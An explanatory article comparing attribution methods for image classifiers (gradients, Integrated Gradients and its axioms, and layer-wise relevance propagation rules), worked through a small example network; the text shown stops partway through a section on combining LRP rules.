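# Comparing attribution methods for image classifiers: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution

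## What does an attribution map show, and how is the simplest one computed?

An attribution map assigns each pixel of an image a number meant to show how much that pixel contributed to a neural network's classification of the image. Software usually draws these numbers as a heatmap, for instance with red where a pixel raised the score of the predicted class and blue where it lowered it. People use such maps to check whether a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" is responding to the dog or to the lawn behind it. Researchers often compare Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. All four are easiest to understand as variations on a simpler quantity, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels.

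### Inside an image classifier

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The usual activation function in vision is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases using labelled examples. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

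Attribution maps usually explain a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), one of the first papers to compute gradient maps for deep image classifiers, gives this reason.

Two datasets and two networks recur in the experiments. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose standard challenge set has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers with weights. Thirteen of these layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

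### The gradient and gradient × input

Nobody can follow VGG-16 by hand, but the arithmetic is the same in a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

f = h1 − h2

Let x1 and x2 be two pixels and f the class score. At x = (2, 1), the hidden units are h1 = 3 and h2 = 0.5, so f = 2.5.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of f with respect to the pixels, and backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output. The score rises by 1 when h1 increases by 1 and falls by 1 when h2 increases by 1, so the backward pass starts with +1 at h1 and −1 at h2. Each ReLU passes its value back unchanged if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Both inputs were positive here, so both values stay the same. Pixel x1 feeds both units with weight 1 and receives 1 − 1 = 0. Pixel x2 feeds h1 with weight 1 and h2 with weight −1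 and receives 1 + 1 = 2, so the gradient is (0, 2).

One backward pass through a real classifier gives such a derivative for every pixel in every colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three at each pixel. They justified the map with a linear approximation in which the score, close to the given image, is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. A large value in the map means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

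Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the small network it is (0 × 2, 2 × 1) = (0, 2), which matches the gradient only because x2 is 1. The estimate is exact for x2, since f(2, 0) = 0.5, a drop of 2. For x1 the estimate is no change, but f(0, 1) = 1, a drop of 1.5.

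The two products also sum to 2, which is 0.5 short of the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) explains the gap by proving that gradient × input sums exactly to the score in a ReLU network without biases. With biases, the remainder is the sum of each bias times the derivative of the score with respect to it. The small network has one bias, −0.5 inside h2, and the derivative of f with respect to it is −1, so their product is the missing 0.5. A ReLU network without biases is generally not linear, so the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is too strong in stating that the sum is complete only for linear functions. In practical networks the remainder need not be small. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit biases from batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network,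 are often much larger than the explicit ones.

Multiplying by the input tends to make a map look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Multiplying also gives every pixel with a value of 0 an attribution of 0, so if black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

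### Flat scores and noisy maps

The error at x1 is an example of saturation. With x2 held at 1, the score rises from 1 to 2.5 as x1 increases from 0 to 1.5. Beyond that the score stays constant, because any further increase in x1 adds the same amount to h1 and h2, and the network subtracts h2. At x1 = 2 the derivative is therefore zero, even though x1 has added 1.5 to the score. Multiplying the derivative by the input doesn't fix this, because the product is still zero.

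The gradient of the same network can also jump. When x1 falls from 1.51 to 1.49, the score barely changes, from 2.50 to 2.49. But h2 switches off, so the gradient goes from (0, 2) to (1, 1), and gradient × input goes from (0, 2) to (1.49, 1). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe such a jump for a single ReLU with a bias of −10. A deep classifier has many ReLUs, and a slight change to the image can switch some of them on or off.

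On photographs, raw gradient maps look like scattered bright specks that only roughly match the object. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives at one pixel along a very short line between two images that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, yet the derivatives changed substantially. They conjectured that the specks are mostly meaningless local variation in the derivatives. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) discusses this explanation alongside two others. Saturation may leave the informative pixels dark, or the map may be accurate because the network really does depend on scattered pixels.

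Later work links some of the noise in gradient maps to the network itself. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded the corner of the ReLU. On average, sharper corners produced gradient maps with more fine-grained variation, both on CIFAR-10 and on the other datasets they tried. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, found something similar with robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to an image. Their raw gradients traced the outline of a goblet where an ordinary classifier's gradients showed noise.

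Differentiation adds to the effect. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features, meaning those that vary rapidly. For example, the derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so differentiating multiplies the wave's amplitude by its frequency ω.

So the speckle depends at least partly on what the network computes. But a bright speck doesn't necessarily mark a pixel that was decisive, and researchers still disagree about whether to smooth the speckle out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats the fluctuations as unstable and averages them away over about 50 noisy copies of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that such smoothing explains a substitute for the network and is less faithful to the original.

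### Three questions a map may answer

An attribution map can be correct for one purpose and misleading for another. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while gradient × input measures how the output divides among the inputs. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose capital in ten years equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient × input ranks the first investment higher, because it produced $105,000 of the final $115,000.

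In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, the paper that introduced PatternAttribution, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) also ask what the network has detected. Their example is an abstract linear model, which can be illustrated with glare. One pixel records the brightness of an object plus the glare over the whole scene, and a second pixel records the glare alone. A model recovers the object's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first.

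- **What is the score sensitive to?** Both pixels equally, with weights 1 and −1.
- **Which part of the input did the model detect?** The object's brightness, which is present only in the first pixel. Kindermans and colleagues call this part the signal.
- **How does the score divide among the pixels?** Once the glare is set aside, all of it belongs to the first pixel.

*Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution* groups methods by the question they address. Plain gradients show sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes. Guided backpropagation tries to show the signal, the part of the input that the network responds to. LRP, Integrated Gradients and PatternAttribution aim to show how much each pixel contributes to the score. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ without either being wrong, and ranking all four methods on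 a single scale means judging them all by one of these questions.

### Two groups of methods

The methods also differ in how they use the network. In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, Alber (2019) separates those that only call the network's function or gradient, repeatedly and on altered inputs, from those that run a custom backward pass.

Integrated Gradients is one of the methods that compute the gradient repeatedly. It averages the true gradients over a series of images between a baseline, often a black image, and the input image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Alber's sample code uses 32 steps, so one map requires 32 gradient computations.

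The other three methods modify backpropagation, sending a quantity from output to input by rules other than those of the ordinary gradient. LRP distributes the class score backward layer by layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but also discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. PatternAttribution uses directions estimated from data. These modified passes typically produce a map faster, but they need access to the network's internal structure, and Alber warns that different ways of splitting the same network into parts can give different maps. The ordinary gradient is by definition a property of the function the network computes, but a method that replaces the rules of differentiation needs separate evidence that its map reflects that function.

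### Comparing maps without a correct one

Researchers use two numbers to express how much a map changes when someone adds noise to the image, alters a setting or manipulates the map on purpose. Both equal 1 for identical maps. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) treats each map as a list of values and divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and doubling every value in one map leaves it unchanged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. For a window in which the maps have means m and n, variances v and w, and covariance c, it is

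SSIM = (2mn + k1)(2c + k2) / ((m² + n² + k1)(v + w + k2)),

where k1 and k2 are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. SSIM is sensitive to local structure and, unlike PCC, to differences in overall level. Neither number measures correctness. Two wrong maps can match perfectly.

Measuring whether an attribution map is correct would require a ground truth, and none exists for a trained network's reasons. People can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the evidence a model relies on is internal and need not lie inside the box. If a map highlights the lawn, either the network used the lawn or the method failed, and we cannot tell which from the picture alone. Ancona and colleagues add that people tend to favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may be closer to the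 network's behaviour. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a bowl of ramen that VGG-16 correctly classified as a soup bowl. One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and the chapter's author could not tell which was right.

There is no unique rule for turning a network's responses to pixel changes into one number per pixel, even though anyone can inspect every weight, change a pixel and run the network again. In the small network, setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 1.5 points and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 2, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 2.5. The separate effects add up to 3.5, so we need a convention for sharing the overlap. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. With photographs, a removed pixel also has to be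 replaced by something, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the replacement problem by using artificial data. They hold that an explanation should identify the features that influence a given model, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation, rather than the features that truly determine the label. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from parts. Researchers can render a bird without its wings, record how far the score falls, and use that fall as the true importance of the wings. The resulting reference values apply to whole parts of artificial images and depend on the convention of removing one part at a time. For networks trained on photographs, researchers mostly rely on indirect tests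 of faithfulness, such as deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the score.

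## How does Integrated Gradients compute a map?

In the small network, gradient × input assigns x1 zero attribution because it uses only the gradient at the image, where the score no longer responds to x1. Integrated Gradients also uses the gradients at points between a baseline and the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. The baseline represents that case, and for an object classifier it is usually a black image.

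### Averaging the gradient along a line

Let x be the image and x' the baseline. The points x' + t(x − x'), with t running from 0 to 1, form a straight line between them. With a black baseline, moving along the line looks like slowly turning up the brightness of the photograph. The attribution of pixel i is

IGi = (xi − x'i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

The integral is the average derivative of the score along the line. Multiplying this rate by the change in the pixel's value gives the amount of score attributed to that pixel.

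In the small network, suppose the image is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the points on the line between them are (2t, t), with t going from 0 to 1. The input to h1 is 3t, so h1 is active for all t above 0. The input to h2 is t − 0.5, so h2 becomes active halfway along the line. The gradient is (1, 1) on the first half and (0, 2) on the second, which averages to (0.5, 1.5). Multiplying this average by the pixel changes gives the map (1, 1.5). The map sums to 2.5, the full score, and x1 now receives credit for the increase it caused on the first half of the line, before its gradient dropped to zero.

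Averaging also removes the jump in gradient × input near x1 = 1.5. When x1 falls from 1.51 to 1.49, Integrated Gradients changes only from about (1.48, 1.02) to (1.49, 1). But *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no upper limit on how fast the map changes with the image.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

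IGi ≈ (xi − x'i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1 to m.

With one step and a zero baseline, this is exactly gradient × input. With five steps in the small network, two points fall before the kink and three after it, so the map is (0.8, 1.6) and sums to 2.4. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear. They advise comparing the map's sum with the difference between the two scores, and adding steps if the sum and the difference don't match.

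"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" tests Integrated Gradients on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and reports that the maps, judged by eye, reflected distinctive features of the objects better than gradient × input did. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the maps concentrated on small lesions in the retina, with positive values around the edge of each lesion and negative values inside. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's architecture.

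### Why the map sums to the difference in scores

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x' + t(x − x')) be the score at point t on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all pixels, of (xi − x'i) times ∂f/∂xi at that point. Integrating the slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. Integrating each term in the sum gives one pixel's attribution, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the image's score.

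The kinks in a ReLU network complicate the proof. The original paper required only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase meets this condition but does not satisfy the theorem. The staircase is a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1, but its slope integrates to 0 because it is flat almost everywhere. Their corrected proof requires that the score have a limit on how fast it can change, as it does in ReLU networks, and that the gradient exist at almost every point of the line.

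The gradient requirement fails if the line runs along a kink instead of crossing it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point of the line, so the derivatives don't exist there and the map is undefined. A program will still return a map, but the result depends on how the function is written. If the derivative of ReLU at zero is set to 0, then ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives (0, 1), while ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1, which is the same function, gives (1, 0).

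### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient × input. Along the line from the baseline to the image, only the scale of the image changes. Scaling the image by a positive factor scales the input to every ReLU by the same factor, so the same units stay on and the gradient stays the same. The average gradient along the line is therefore the gradient at the image.

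Without its bias of −0.5, for example, the small network has a score of 2 at (2, 1). Both methods then give the map (0, 2), even though setting x1 to zero would lower the score by 1. Along the line from the baseline to the image, x1 and x2 grow together, and the effects of x1 on h1 and h2 cancel at every point. Averaging helps with saturation only if the gradient changes somewhere along this line. In practice the gradient generally does change, since most classifiers have biases.

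### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished errors in the map from errors in the network. For example, deleting the highlighted pixels may lower the score simply because the resulting image is unnatural.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if an image differs from the baseline in only one pixel and the two get different scores, that pixel receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate the axiom because of saturation, as they do for x1 in the small network when the baseline is (0, 1) and the image is (2, 1). Guided backpropagation also violates it, because it can give zero to a pixel that lowers the score. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution, so by completeness the pixel that differs receives the whole change in score.

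A companion axiom, which some papers call dummy, requires zero attribution for any pixel that never affects the score. Sharing the score equally among all pixels would satisfy completeness but violate this axiom.

Implementation invariance requires identical maps for any two networks that always produce the same output. Consider these two:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

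The two networks agree for every input, since both output zero whenever x1 is below 1. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two networks get different maps from LRP, and also from DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input. The chain rule gives the same derivative however a function is split into steps, but the finite differences that these methods use in place of derivatives don't have this property. In practice, two training runs could produce the same function with different weights, and the maps from these methods would then differ for reasons unrelated to the network's behaviour.

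Linearity requires that if a score is a·f1 + b·f2, its map is a times the map of f1 plus b times the map of f2. The map for "dog score minus cat score" must therefore equal the dog map minus the cat map. Maps of absolute gradients break this rule. The functions x1 and −x1 each have an absolute gradient of 1, so their maps sum to 2, but the functions themselves sum to zero everywhere, which gives a map of zero.

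The last axiom, symmetry, requires two pixels to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the score and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas illustrate it with the score x1 · x2 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x1 is the area under the path, and that of x2 is the area above it. The straight line gives each pixel 0.5, while a path that bends towards one side gives one pixel a larger attribution than the other.

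### Is it the only method that satisfies them?

The original paper uses the term "path method" for integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the image, and the proof of completeness works for all such methods. In the small network, changing x1 first and then x2 gives the map (0.5, 2), while changing x2 first gives (1.5, 1), and both maps sum to 2.5. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line still satisfy the original axioms, except possibly symmetry.

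Another option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each pixel's effect on the score over every order in which the pixels could switch from their baseline values to their image values. In the small network it is also (1, 1.5), but the two methods' results can differ. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the entire score to x1, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also object to the amount of computation, since a single ordering for a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network.

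The original paper claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Mathematicians later found errors in both claims.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't carry over. It requires that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody pays a negative share, but a class score can rise or fall as a pixel brightens. Without those restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, and they can give odd results. For example, a path can start at (0, 0), go around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then go through (1, 0) to end at (1, 1). For the score x1 · x2, this path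 attributes −1 to x1 and 2 to x2, even though raising x1 never lowers the score anywhere in the square.

To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their image values never lowers the score, no attribution may be negative. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never move a pixel back towards its baseline value. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so the corrected theorem still allows methods other than Integrated Gradients.

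Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only to pixels that match each other in both the image and the baseline, so the path can curve in all other cases. Lerma and Lucas constructed a curved path that satisfies the axiom, but they describe it as artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by also requiring that attributions stay the same when the units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every image and baseline, and among paths that never double back, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

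One of their theorems also singles out Integrated Gradients without assuming a path. For functions smooth enough to have convergent power series, Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets two conditions. It divides every product among the inputs in proportion to how many factors each contributes, and its maps for better and better polynomial approximations converge to the map for the function itself. For example, with a zero baseline, the score x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 at (2, 2) is a product of 101 factors, 100 of which are x1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of the score, while the Shapley value gives it half.

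Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms, but people can reasonably reject those axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. The online essay *Interpretability* defends Integrated Gradients as "decent" but acknowledges that the most widely supported axioms narrow the choice only to the class of path methods.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual axioms are already too restrictive. They prove that, for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, and whose maps change little when the model's outputs change little, produces a map equal to the gradient times the difference between image and baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder shrinks to zero as the model approaches a linear function. But the bound also grows with the number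 of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the theorem still allows very different maps on real images.

### What the map can't tell about nearby images

A map that satisfies every axiom can still fail to answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that users of any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing when they infer a model's behavior from its attributions. The proof requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The result covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. It applies to common tasks such as predicting how the model responds to small changes, finding spurious features,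 and working out what someone would have to change to get a different decision.

A single pixel is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the image 2, and compare two models:

a = x/2

b = x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5)

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be 1 for both models. But at the image, brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because it is 0.5 for the first and −1 for the second.

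The same trick works when the input has many pixels. We can add to the score a function of one pixel alone that is zero near the pixel's value in the image and −c at its baseline value. The score doesn't change for any image close to the original, but by linearity and completeness, the pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution rises by c, which can be any number. So we can't infer anything certain from that attribution alone about how the network behaves near the image.

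Defenders of Integrated Gradients can answer that this test measures something the method doesn't. Ancona and colleagues class it as a global attribution method, which describes a pixel's effect relative to a baseline rather than the score's sensitivity at the image. In the one-pixel example, an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the score's change from 0 to 1.

They can also point out that the theorem shows only that misleading networks exist within a rich class, not that training tends to produce them. The problem disappears for a linear model, where each attribution is the pixel's weight times its change from the baseline, so the user can recover the weight by dividing by that change.

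These replies defend the method but narrow its use. A user who sees only the map cannot tell whether the network behaves simply between the baseline and the image. People also often consult a map to learn what would happen if part of the image changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining that task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which they find can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For example, a user who wants to know whether a brighter lawn would raise the dog score can brighten the lawn in the image and run the model again.

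The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from the attribution values. The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is misleading because Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### Why it runs unchanged on vision transformers

Integrated Gradients needs only the ordinary gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which standard software provides for any differentiable network, so the same loop works on VGG-16 and on a vision transformer. Methods that modify backpropagation need a rule for every operation like attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from image patches, with weights it computes from the image itself.

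Completeness also holds for networks with attention. The results of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cover networks with softmax layers, shortcut connections and any other layer made of functions that have convergent power series. This includes attention, which consists of sums, products and softmax. With other methods, completeness can fail when a network contains products. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), for which DeepLIFT's attributions do not sum to the change in the output, while those of Integrated Gradients do.

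## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute a map?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's portion among the units that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) and called the divided quantity relevance. Every kind of layer needs a rule for dividing relevance. Researchers have proposed many, and two rules can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

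### Conservation

Every version of LRP starts from conservation, the requirement that the relevances in each layer add up to the class score:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (pixels)

Conservation resembles completeness, but the pixels' relevances should sum to the score itself rather than to its difference from the score at a baseline, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline image. In practice the sum is usually a little more or less than the score, because the biases receive some of the relevance.

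Conservation alone rules out few maps. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that assigning the entire score to the first pixel would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues likewise present LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. The meaning of a map therefore depends mostly on the rule that divides the relevance.

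### The basic rule

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image. Let a_i be the activation of unit i and w_ij the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. Unit i contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij, and the total input to unit j is z_j = Σ z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. Then

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

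Relevance passes through the activation function unchanged, so the rule never uses a derivative. This let Bach and colleagues apply the same idea to older image classifiers that contain discontinuous steps. For one such classifier, trained on photographs of everyday objects, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane.

In the small network at (2, 1), the score of 2.5 is the sum of 3 from h1 and −0.5 from h2, so these are the relevances of the two units. The inputs to h1 are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, and the rule divides its relevance of 3 into those amounts. The inputs to h2 are 2 from x1, −1 from x2 and −0.5 from the bias, which add up to 0.5. Dividing the relevance of −0.5 in these proportions gives −2 to x1, 1 to x2 and 0.5 to the bias. The total is 2 − 2 = 0 for pixel x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2, so the map is (0, 2). The remaining 0.5 of the score goes to the bias.

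### When LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Gradient × input gives the same map, (0, 2), and this is no accident. Suppose each unit's relevance equals its activation times some factor, R_j = a_j · c_j. This holds at the output, where the factor is 1. Substituting it into the rule gives the factor one layer down:

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

Ordinary backpropagation computes the same sum with the derivative of the activation function in place of a_j / z_j. For a ReLU the two are equal, since both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The factor at each pixel is therefore the gradient, and the relevance is the gradient times the pixel's value.

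Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that LRP-0, with or without a tiny stabilising constant, equals the input times a modified gradient. This gradient replaces the derivative of each activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. If the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP-0 reduces to gradient × input. Their framework also covers pooling but excludes layers that multiply two computed quantities.

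With other activation functions, the ratio can be very different from the derivative. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, outputs about 0.70 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 70, while the derivative is about 0.5. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-0 with a small stabiliser failed to give meaningful maps for networks with softplus or sigmoid activations. They suspect that such ratios concentrate the relevance on a few pixels.

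The equality also requires including the bias in z_j. At the input (3, 1), LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both of the equivalent networks from the discussion of implementation invariance. If the bias is left out of the denominator, the rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. So whether LRP treats equivalent networks alike can depend on whether a program includes the bias in the denominator.

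In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 therefore also matches Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Many disagreements between LRP and the gradient methods come from LRP's other rules.

### Rules that limit cancellation

The shares in LRP-0 can be much larger than the relevance they divide. For example, if a relevance of 1 arrives at h2, x1 receives 4, x2 receives −2 and the bias receives −1. The shares are large because the contributions to h2 nearly cancel, which makes the denominator z_j small. As z_j approaches zero, the shares can grow without limit.

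The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance, especially at units whose inputs are weak or contradictory. If ε is very large, hardly any relevance reaches the pixels.

The γ rule favours positive contributions by increasing every positive weight. Writing w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, and leaving out the bias for brevity, the rule is

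R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j.

With γ = 0 this is LRP-0. As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less and less.

The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the sums of the positive and of the negative contributions to unit j. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the β in their paper has the opposite sign. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive contributions remain. For inputs that are never negative, such as ReLU activations, this is the z+ rule:

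R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k w_kj⁺ · R_j

Pixels need separate treatment because preprocessing usually subtracts an average brightness, which makes some values negative. The zB rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, l and h:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻) · R_j

Unlike gradient × input, this rule can assign positive relevance to a black pixel coded as 0 if the unit responds to darkness at that position.

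The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 at h2. The value of ε is far larger than usual, and the zB row assumes that pixel values lie between 0 and 2.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias | Absorbed by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −2 | −1 | – |
| ε = 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | – |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.33 | – |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| zB | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | – |

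Applying the z+ rule throughout the network reverses the pixels' ranking under LRP-0. At the output, h1 contributes 3 and h2 contributes −0.5. The rule ignores the negative contribution, so h1 receives the full 2.5. This is split in proportion to h1's inputs, 2 and 1, which gives a map of about (1.67, 0.83). x1 therefore receives two thirds of the score, up from zero under LRP-0. The Integrated Gradients map, (1, 1.5), falls between the two LRP maps.

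The z+ map sums exactly to the score but barely reflects h2. If we deleted h2, the score would be 3 and the map would be (2, 1), which has the same proportions as before. In deep networks, this insensitivity compounds from layer to layer. The rule also makes every pixel's relevance negative or zero when the class score is negative, even for pixels that raised the score, because all its shares are positive.

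### Why practitioners combine rules

Early applications used one rule throughout the network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect on VGG-16 with a photograph of a cat and a dog. LRP-0 gives the same speckled map as gradient × input, as expected from their equivalence. The αβ rule gives clean maps, but those for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlight much the same areas.

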